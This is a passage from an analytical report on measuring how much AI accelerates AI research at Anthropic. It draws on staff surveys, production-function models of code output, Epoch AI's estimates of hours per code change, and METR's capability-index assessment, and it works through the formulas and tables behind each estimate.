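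The surveys also had different respondents. The Opus 4.5 figure came from heavy users, while the Mythos Preview poll covered 130 people across research teams. The median stayed at 2 from November to February, then doubled in about a month. If the gain had doubled steadily every two months, it would have risen from 1 to almost 3 by February. A large jump in the model's ability could explain the uneven growth, since Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's earlier trend. The AI Futures Project corrects for the jump and gets a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

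Other people estimate slower growth. In METR's survey, the median value uplift was 2 for March 2026. When asked questions with the same wording about other dates, respondents recalled 1.3 for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Greenblatt's guesses for Anthropic rose from about 1.3 with Opus 4.5 to 1.55 with Mythos Preview.

| Figures | Speedup | Period | Doubling time of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
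| Anthropic staff surveys | 1.25 to 4 | 7 months | 2 months |
| Amodei's estimates | 1.05 to between 1.15 and 1.20 | 6 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Greenblatt's guesses | 1.3 to 1.55 | About 4.5 months | About 5 months |
| METR's respondents, looking back | 1.3 to 2 | 12 months | 7 months |
| METR's respondents, looking ahead | 2 to 2.5 | 12 months | 21 months |

These rows measure different quantities, but converting a small labor gain into a progress gain multiplies it by a roughly constant factor, which has little effect on the doubling time. The rows therefore differ mostly because of real disagreements.

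METR asked the same people the same question about each date, which makes the answers easier to compare, but respondents had to remember how useful AI was a year earlier. Their recalled figure of 1.3 is close to the speedup that developers in METR's first trial expected at the time, so it may be an overestimate too. If the true value was lower, growth since then has been faster than the table shows.

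They expected the uplift to rise by 0.5 in the next year, after a rise of 0.7 in the last one. That looks more like a linear extrapolation than a forecast of exponential growth. They may also believe that the remaining work is harder to speed up, but people who don't forecast AI for a living have often underestimated this kind of growth.

The backward-looking figures support a doubling time for the gain of between two and seven months. They all show the gain growing quickly, but the range is too wide for a forecaster to treat the growth rate as known.

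### How to run a better survey

The biggest improvement to these surveys would be to define the quantity being estimated. METR recommends asking about the value that AI adds to a person's work rather than its speed. The question should also specify whether people are answering for themselves or for the company, and what they are comparing against, because "without AI" and "without the newest model" can give very different answers. Greenblatt wants Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, which would at least let outsiders tell which quantity an average of 4 refers to.

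When asking how much AI helps, METR suggests giving priority to managers and staff who study productivity over the people doing the work. Managers and productivity researchers may judge better because they see what a team delivers rather than how easy the work felt. But managers may know little about how someone completed a particular task, and those who have spent heavily on AI or report to investors have reasons to give a high figure. Asking managers and employees about the same projects would show how much their estimates differ.

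Greenblatt is most interested in hearing from employees who know exactly what each notion of uplift means and follow AI forecasting, rather than from a representative sample of staff. These employees are less likely to confuse speeding up a task with speeding up research overall, but a small group of people who discuss AI forecasts with each other may share the same mistakes. A company could survey a random sample of staff and report the well-informed group's answers separately.

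Larger samples would help too. Suppose individual answers typically differ from the average by a factor of two. With 16 respondents, a reported average of 2 would have a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 2.8. With 130 respondents, an average of 4 would have an interval from about 3.6 to 4.5. These intervals cover only random variation, so if the question is vague, a larger survey would narrow the interval without making it clearer what respondents were estimating.

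Anthropic could fix some of the problems in its risk survey with little effort. METR recommends neutral wording and either an option for chances below 1% or a box where people can enter any percentage. It also wants Anthropic to report how long each respondent had used the model and what kind of access they had. A company that follows up on answers should contact a random selection of respondents, including those who gave low answers. Surveys should also be short, since many people in METR's own survey complained of fatigue.

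To measure a trend, a company should ask the same people the same questions every few months. Someone who always reports double the true gain will then distort the estimated gain but not its growth rate, and changes in who responds can't produce a false trend. METR wants to survey its respondents again, which would also let it compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report then. A match wouldn't prove that either figure was right, because the same bias could affect both.

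METR suggests testing people's answers against what they actually do by asking what payment they would accept to lose AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them. People would have a reason to answer carefully, and if the company chose at random who lost access, it could also compare how much valuable work the two groups delivered.

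## Inferring researcher speedup from code output

Code output is a record of what people produced, so it doesn't depend on their beliefs about AI. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as before coding agents. This doesn't translate directly into 8 times as much research, because coding is only part of the job and some code matters more than other code. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR analyzed the figure and concluded that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers a labor uplift of more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

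### What Anthropic counted

The measure is lines of code merged per engineer per day. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic describes the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and as 2024 in another, while Kwa uses 2021–2024. The last two baselines are equivalent because output was flat in those years. If the baseline included 2025, the growth since 2024 would be more than eightfold.

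Anthropic warns that the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. One reader of Kwa's analysis thought staff might still favor coding because it is easy to see and the company publicizes it.

### The square-root estimate

Kwa starts with the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

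Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, and N is the amount of everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. All three are relative to their levels before AI, so they start at 1. β is the share of work time that coding took before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and doesn't help with anything else, the labor uplift is

U = M^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Raising that to Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives a progress multiplier of 1.77.

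The fixed-proportions formula would allow an uplift of at most 2 here. Cobb-Douglas gives a higher uplift because extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher might test five ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. But each extra line adds less than the one before, and at 8 times the old output, one more line adds about 35% of what it would have added before AI.

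The table applies the same formula to the earlier quarters that Kwa gives.

| Quarter | Code per contributor (2021–2024 = 1) | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.41 |
| Q2 2026 (first half or so) | 8.0 | 2.83 |

Employees in Anthropic's 2025 study reported a 50% productivity gain, close to the estimated speedup of 1.58 for the end of that year. By March 2026 the median answer was about 4, far above the estimate of 2.41. AI's help with work other than coding, which the formula leaves out, could explain some of the difference. If AI also made that work 1.3 times faster, the estimate for the second quarter would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. But to raise 2.41 to 4, AI would have to make all the other work 2.75 times faster, which seems unlikely.

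### Changing the elasticity of substitution

Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily code can make up for a lack of other work. The constant-elasticity formula leaves this open:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. At σ = 0, research needs the two in a fixed ratio. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values code replaces other work more easily.

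Let g be the speedup per hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research, both before and after AI, the uplift is

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but it determines how much code people write:

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

With M set to 8, a modeller can choose a value of σ and solve the two equations for g and U. At σ = 2 and β = 0.5, for instance, U is (g + 1)/2 and M is g²/U, which gives a coding speedup (g) of 4.8 and an uplift (U) of 2.91. The table shows three of Kwa's rows.

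| σ | Coding speedup (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes, although the coding speedup varies almost fivefold. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift time from coding to that other work as coding gets faster. They would produce 8 times the code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for their other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount of code.

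How closely these effects cancel is partly a coincidence. For values of σ near 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The middle term is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. The estimate for the end of 2025 is more sensitive to σ. With M at 2.5, the uplift is 1.72 at σ = 0.5 and 1.45 at σ = 2, so the gain above 1 is 60% larger at the lower σ. The current estimate would also be more sensitive to σ if the true rise in code were well below eightfold.

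Even so, Kwa makes a good case for using code output rather than coding speed when both are available. If a trial found that AI makes coding 5 times faster, the uplift would be anywhere from 1.9 at σ = 0.5 to 3 at σ = 2, because a speedup alone doesn't show whether people found the extra code worth writing.

### Why an eightfold rise rules out strict bottlenecks

If research needed code and other work in a fixed ratio, people would have no reason to write 8 times as much code. Even if coding were instant, they could at most double the other half of their work, which would then need only twice as much code, so three quarters of Anthropic's code would be useless.

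Kwa argues that σ is at least 0.5, because lower values would require a coding speedup above 23x and mean that researchers spend less than 17% of their time coding. At σ = 0.3, the speedup would be about 114x and the coding share would be 3.5%, which he finds implausibly low.

This argument depends on people spending their time well. One reader pointed out that someone confident that code is a poor substitute for other work could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff write too much code. Coding with AI can be fun, and many participants in METR's first trial kept using their AI tool even though it had slowed them down.

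Misused time could have a very large effect. Suppose coding becomes 5.7 times faster and researchers increase their coding time from 50% to 70%. They then write 8 times as much code and do 40% less of everything else. If σ is 1.5, this is the best use of their time and the uplift is 2.86. If σ is 0.5, the uplift is only 1.12, and they would have reached about 2 by coding less. This is an extreme case, but the eightfold rise in code would be the same for either value of σ.

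Data on how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would help to estimate σ. If the share of time they spend coding has hardly changed since before AI, σ is near 1, and if it has fallen, σ is lower. There is little public evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. If that time came out of coding, it would suggest that σ is below 1. But the figure covers all staff, not just researchers, and the company tripled in size within a year, which would probably have led to more meetings anyway.

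### Low-stakes code

AI probably speeds up writing a script that draws one chart more than it speeds up writing the code for an expensive training run. Kwa therefore built a second version that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. It assumes the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code implies a threefold speedup on high-stakes code. It sets the elasticity of substitution to 0.5 between the two kinds of code and to 1 between code as a whole and other work.

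| Low-stakes share of earlier coding time | Speedup on low-stakes code | Speedup on high-stakes code | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

In the middle row, low-stakes code takes about a quarter of coding time but makes up about three quarters of the lines. The eightfold rise in lines is therefore equivalent to a 6.2-fold rise in code with the old mix, and the uplift is the square root of 6.2.

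Kwa considers shares below 30% implausible because they would require a speedup of more than 45x on low-stakes code, and shares above 90% implausible because they would leave too little time for code review and large experiments. The results are less stable than in the first version. For shares between 30% and 90%, varying the elasticity between the two kinds of code changes the uplift by up to 17%.

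### Wordier code

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa checked this with data from METR's first developer trial, using the ten developers who had finished tasks both with and without AI. They added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), though Kwa calls this estimate sketchy.

If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. The square-root estimate then falls from 2.83 to 2.09, and the version with low-stakes code falls from a range of 2.33 to 2.66 to a range of 1.84 to 2.08. At the ends of the trial's interval, the square-root estimate would be 2.56 or 1.76. Adjusting for wordiness alone could therefore lower the estimated uplift to about 2, though probably not much further.

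The trial used early-2025 tools, and current models may be more or less verbose. One reader guessed that AI writes 25–66% more lines for the same function, or 50–100% more if the count includes extra tests and instruction files for agents. The reader expected verbosity to be worse in research code, because people clean it up less than production code.

Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by more than a factor of about 2. At the end of 2025, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, yet output was only 2.5 times the baseline. Output then more than tripled in two quarters, and later models don't seem much wordier. This is a good argument about the recent growth, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier rise to 2.5 times the baseline was real. Kwa adds that code may get wordier as coding gets faster, because people no longer have time to read it.

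The number of commits (saved sets of changes) doesn't depend on how long the code is. Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study by Wilmers and colleagues, reports that commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Lines per contributor rose 3.2-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Longer commits don't seem to explain the growth, though the periods may not match and agents may save their work in smaller pieces than people do.

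It would be fairly easy to test directly whether AI code is wordier than human code. A reader suggested taking large samples of each and having a model delete as many lines as it can without changing what the code does. If the AI code shrank more, the difference would show how much wordier it was. Anthropic could do this with its own code.

### Code of little use

Code can be concise and still contribute little to research. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a map of all the tasks in a project and code that redoes a project's whole statistical analysis for a single sanity check, neither of which anyone would have written by hand.

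Such code must be worth something if people spend their time sensibly. If AI makes a coding task 25 times faster, the task is worth doing when the resulting code has at least 1/25 of the value of ordinary code that takes the same time to write by hand. Suppose half of Anthropic's lines are worth between 5% and 20% as much as normal code. The eightfold rise is then equivalent to a 4.2- to 4.8-fold rise in normal code, and the square-root estimate falls to between 2.05 and 2.19. This may discount some code twice, because the formula already gives extra lines less value.

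Redwood Research similarly guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes very low-value code easy to produce. A commenter replied that good companies hold developers responsible for what they merge, so the quality of merged code would have had to fall a lot for this explanation to hold.

Wilmers and colleagues compared the quality of code that agents and people had added to the same directory, under the same employee's name and in the same month. According to Park, they found no difference in how often staff later deleted or reverted it. That counts against the idea that agents mostly write bad code. It is weaker evidence of usefulness, because a working tool that nobody needs can stay in the codebase for years.

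They also found that more of the work now consists of managing agents. An automated classifier sorted 2,000 one-line summaries of chats with Claude, and the share about tasks such as monitoring agents or planning the agents' work rose from 10% to 22%. Some of the code from such chats exists only because the company uses agents. It may still be useful, but counting it as extra research output would be a mistake.

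Data from other companies suggest that much of the extra code never reaches users. DeLong's *Programmer "Productivity"* quotes *Financial Times* figures showing that coders created or edited almost 300% more files and submitted 150% more work for review, but full software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't rise at all. This fits what Chen and Stratton found. Neither releases nor downloads measure value perfectly, since a release can contain more than it used to and downloads depend on demand. But for a nearly fourfold increase in files, the square-root formula would predict about twice the output, well above the 30% rise in releases.

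Two readers of Kwa's analysis raised further objections. One argued that most of the new code probably goes into products such as Claude Code. That may be sensible for a company that wants customers, but it does little for AI research. The other, who builds products with agents, said product ideas are now the main bottleneck. The team can test more ideas with AI but finds good ones about as often as before. If research is like this, σ is lower than Kwa thinks and some of the extra code is wasted.

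### Disagreement within METR

Kwa presents the conclusion as his own and notes that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who co-wrote METR's paper on its first trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one measure. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. The square-root estimate is then about 1.6.

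Kwa accepts that each of these problems is plausible, but he thinks the uplift would fall below 2 only if they were very large and AI also gave little help with other work. But Rush's example needs no extreme assumption, because two moderate discounts multiply. An uplift somewhat below 2 therefore seems quite possible on this evidence, though one near 1 would require most of the extra code to be worthless or people to be seriously misusing their time.

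Rush is also more worried than Kwa about whose code the figure covers. Anthropic divides by the number of people who merged any code in the previous twelve months, so the average probably falls if salespeople start coding and rises if occasional contributors stop. Wilmers and colleagues avoid this problem by following individuals. They compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't, and the adopters added much more code afterwards. But engineers chose when to adopt, and some may have done so just as they started a project that needed a lot of code.

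The eightfold figure is also a mean, so inferring uplift from it can overstate the average uplift when gains are uneven. Suppose ten people used to write the same amount of code. One now runs many agents and merges 62 times as much, while the other nine merge twice as much. The mean rise is eightfold. If uplift is the square root of the rise in code, the ten individual uplifts average 2.06, but the square root of the mean rise is 2.83. Publishing the median, or the share of code from the top tenth of contributors, would show how much this matters.

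### The coding share

All the estimates so far assume that coding used to take half of researchers' time. Kwa is very unsure of that figure and says a fuller analysis should vary it. The table varies it for three possible multipliers on code output: the reported 8, the 4.4 left after correcting for wordiness, and Rush's 2.5.

| Earlier coding share (β) | Code up 8 times | Code up 4.4 times | Code up 2.5 times |
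|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87 | 1.56 | 1.32 |
| 40% | 2.30 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 2.09 | 1.58 |
| 60% | 3.48 | 2.42 | 1.73 |

Changing the coding share from 50% to 30% lowers the estimate by more than correcting for wordiness does. Making both changes puts the estimated uplift well below 2. The coding share should be for the people Anthropic counted. They all merge code, so they probably spent more time coding than research staff as a whole did. An uplift calculated for them would then be too high for the whole staff.

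### Estimating the time behind each change

Instead of counting lines, Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long each change would have taken by hand. It studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. The analysis had four steps:

1. Collect the 7,524 changes merged in that period, leaving out a few that brought in code written elsewhere.
2. Show each one to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ask how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would need without AI. The instructions told them to judge difficulty rather than length.
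3. Take the middle estimate and divide it equally among the days on which the contributor worked on the change.
4. Add up the hours for each contributor on each day.

The main results cover 41 core contributors. A contributor-day is a day when one of them worked on a change that was later merged.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of unaided work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
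| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, about one day in twelve contained more work than an unaided engineer could do even without sleeping. Epoch AI compares this with 2% a year earlier, but that 2% represents only two days. The rise from the end of 2025 is based on much more data and coincides with the jump in Anthropic's code output.

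Estimating a speedup from these shares requires an assumption about how the hours are distributed. As a rough estimate, if they follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average contributor's output per day rose from about 5 hours' worth of unaided work at the end of 2025 to about 10 in the second quarter of 2026. Output therefore doubled by this measure, while lines of code at Anthropic rose 3.2-fold. Wordier code may explain some of the difference, since the judges were supposed to ignore length, but the two companies may also differ.

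The trend is more reliable than the estimated hours. The three models ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but for a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If every estimate were double the true value, the days that seem to contain 24 hours of work would contain 12, which a determined engineer could manage unaided. METR found that models came within a factor of 2 to 3 of human estimates, but its models read full records of the work, so that finding doesn't apply here. Giving the three models more time to think, or letting them see all of the code, made little difference on a sample of 20 changes, which suggests that the results are stable but doesn't show that they are accurate.

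Dividing the hours among days is also uncertain, because Epoch AI inferred the days from commit dates. An engineer who worked on something for a week and committed it all on Friday would appear to have done a week's work in a day, which overstates daily output. OpenAI's staff presumably also write private code, and missing it understates their output.

Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because some of the changes may be "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have done by hand. Codex is also a commercial product, so even perfect estimates would measure the speed of software engineering, not the speed of AI research.

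## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up and how much is due to AI

If AI makes research faster, the resulting models should improve faster. A modeller can therefore measure how quickly models are gaining capability, compare that with the pace of an earlier period, and subtract the part of the change that has other causes. The remainder is an estimate of the progress multiplier that requires no conversion from tasks or lines of code and already accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments.

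This method is difficult because it needs a scale on which a gain this year means the same as a gain two years ago, and an estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, reports that they held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which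 also includes metrics from separate stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of AI speedup and forecasts for a future model.

The list includes benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. As Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR could date such a model by the day it became available to most employees. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. Including their scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in a recent Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The added scores also make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz points out that this argument would be possible with public models alone.

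The table shows METR's results. Each figure is the pace of improvement since October 2025 divided by the earlier pace.

| Analysis | Pace relative to earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

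AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The overall judgment compares the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only "well-specified" tasks. It is based on the index and other evidence, including some that METR could not publish. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it.

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and would be a reason to prefer 1.4. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, but that would not be a reason to prefer the lower figure.

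METR also guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". So any acceleration that AI has caused comes mainly from AI helping people.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to Bot Mutiny, METR lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things it saw but couldn't describe. Full publication might not resolve the question, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. METR also disclosed two facts relevant to its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that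 conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR reached any conclusion.

### Getting a pace from an index

An index like AECI has to put models on one scale even though they took different tests. Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index that it built from mathematics benchmarks:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

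Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the results at once, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The next step is to plot the scores against dates and fit one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The acceleration is the second slope divided by the first.

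The measured acceleration can depend heavily on where the break in the trend is placed. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic first placed the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and the slope rose from 15.5 points a year before it to 28.8 after it, a factor of 1.86. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The 67.4 figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced shortly afterwards, was back on the old trend.

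METR had about half a year of additional models, so its estimate is less fragile. But Brinsa notes that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore the better one for modellers to use, and at its lower end there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

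### Whether a point means the same at every level

In the formula above, raising θ by one unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^a, whether the model is weak or strong. In that sense, a one-unit gain means the same thing everywhere on the scale, provided that the curve has the right shape and the hard questions distinguish between models as well as the easy ones did.

The second condition becomes harder to meet as benchmarks saturate, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's increasingly have. Improving from 50 to 51 right answers out of 100 raises a model's odds of answering correctly by 4%, while improving from 98 to 99 doubles them. Near the top of a benchmark, a single question with a wrong answer key can therefore look like a large difference in ability.

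A takeoff model needs a measure of research effort, which even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't provide. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 28.5, or 1.9 times as many. If each point now takes only 70% as much research as before, perhaps because the newer benchmarks resemble the tasks that companies train on, the research behind those 28.5 points would previously have produced about 20, so research is only 1.33 times as fast. If each point takes 30% more research than before, research is almost 2.5 times as fast. These percentages are invented, but AECI alone can't rule them out.

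A measure with a natural unit, such as METR's time horizons, offers a partial check. Their doubling time has fallen from about 7 months to about 3.6, which is also 1.9 times as fast. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earlier figure covers 2019 to 2025, a much longer period than the Anthropic assessment does, and the tasks are again mostly checkable. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR itself says the acceleration may be limited to such tasks.

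### From an acceleration to a multiplier

The simplest way to use METR's two estimates is to credit AI with its share of the gain above the old pace:

AI's contribution = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

By this calculation, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the historical one. But a progress multiplier is today's pace divided by what it would be without AI. The other causes account for the remaining 20% of the gain, so without AI the pace would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the historical one, and the multiplier is 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.61. The table shows both results for other values of the measured acceleration, with AI's share held at 80%.

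| Measured acceleration | Historical pace plus AI's contribution | Today's pace divided by the pace without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 2.10 |

The last column fits the definition in *Takeoff Forecast* better. Its values are still slightly too low, because AI already helped a little in the earlier period. If AI made research 5% faster then, the multiplier in the third row is 1.68 instead of 1.61.

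The 80% share is much less certain than the 1.9 acceleration. METR derived the acceleration from scores, and others could in principle repeat the calculation. The share depends on a subjective estimate of what would have happened at a company with Anthropic's staff, chips and ideas but no AI, and no such company exists. METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, faster growth in training compute. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the rest. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

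METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main factor by October 2026. This is consistent with what Anthropic wrote about Mythos Preview in April. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, and it said that the models available at the time had given little help. But if METR is right, AI became the main cause while the pace of progress stayed roughly the same. That could happen if a human advance gave a temporary boost that faded as AI's help grew. The scores are also too noisy to rule out a dip between the two boosts.

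Without that comparison, we could also underestimate AI's contribution, because research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas. If Anthropic's pace without AI would have fallen to 0.9 of its historical level, the multiplier is 2.1 and AI accounts for more than 100% of the acceleration.

### How much faster the researchers must be

As Greenblatt's rule of thumb implies, doubling the pace of progress requires much more than twice as much labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the argument in three steps:

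1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally to better algorithms, the labor uplift has to be the square of the speedup in algorithms, which is between 4 and 9.
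3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it takes a growing labor uplift to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the uplift may need to be about 10.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted material. The figure of 10 is a serial uplift, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every calendar day. It is close to the average of 12 in Anthropic's informal staff polls that month, though METR considers those very loose evidence.

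METR's central estimates give a lower figure. This calculation sets the historical pace at 1 and assumes that algorithms contribute two thirds of it, which is Greenblatt's estimate, and training compute contributes the other third. The pace is now 1.9. Compute still contributes 0.33, so algorithms contribute 1.57. Without AI, the total would be 1.18, with algorithms contributing 0.85. AI therefore makes algorithms improve 1.85 times as fast. With Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, this requires a labor uplift of 1.85^(1/0.55), or about 3.1.

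The same steps give a labor uplift of 1.2 if the measured acceleration is 1.1, 1.9 if it is 1.4, and 5.1 if it is 2.9. Kwa's July estimate of about 2.5, based on code output, is well inside that range. Cotra's figure is higher mainly because she attributes roughly the whole doubling to AI and adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

In models where each further improvement takes more work than the last, a fixed labor uplift raises the pace only temporarily. So if AI has enabled Anthropic to sustain a doubled pace for a year, AI's help must have grown during that year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

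On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. This supports METR's conclusion that training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. A larger share of progress from algorithms also lowers the labor uplift needed. For illustration, if algorithms supply 90% of progress instead of two thirds, the uplift falls from 3.1 to about 2.5.

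### Computing power for experiments

Compute could still explain some of the acceleration even if training compute is ruled out, because companies also use a great deal of compute to test ideas. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Counting this increase separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

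In Greenblatt's formula, if labor and experimental compute both rise by the same factor above their old trends, the pace of algorithmic progress rises by that factor too. Labor then needs to rise by only 1.85 times to make algorithms improve 1.85 times as fast, instead of the 3.1 times needed if compute stays on trend. If AI supplied the extra labor and Anthropic bought the extra compute, AI alone would make algorithms improve 1.85^0.55, or about 1.4, times as fast. Without AI, the overall pace would be about 1.45 times the historical one. AI would therefore account for half of the acceleration, and the progress multiplier would fall from 1.61 to 1.31.

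It is debatable whether this extra compute counts as an effect of AI. Anthropic may have bought some of it only because AI gave researchers more ideas to test, in which case removing AI would eventually remove that compute too. But most takeoff models already treat compute as a separate input, so including it in the multiplier would count it twice. Modellers need the smaller figure if their model has a separate term for experimental compute. Tadepalli's argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, and quarterly records of the compute used for experiments would show whether Anthropic did so in the proportion he supposes.

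### A change of training method

Another objection is that OpenAI may have had a similar acceleration before Anthropic did, without help from AI agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments that nostalgebraist has added to since 2024, responds to METR's assessment by looking at each company's scores separately. In 2024, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI introduced reasoning models at that time, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Although each company sped up once, the best score across the industry never sped up twice. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which weren't good enough then.

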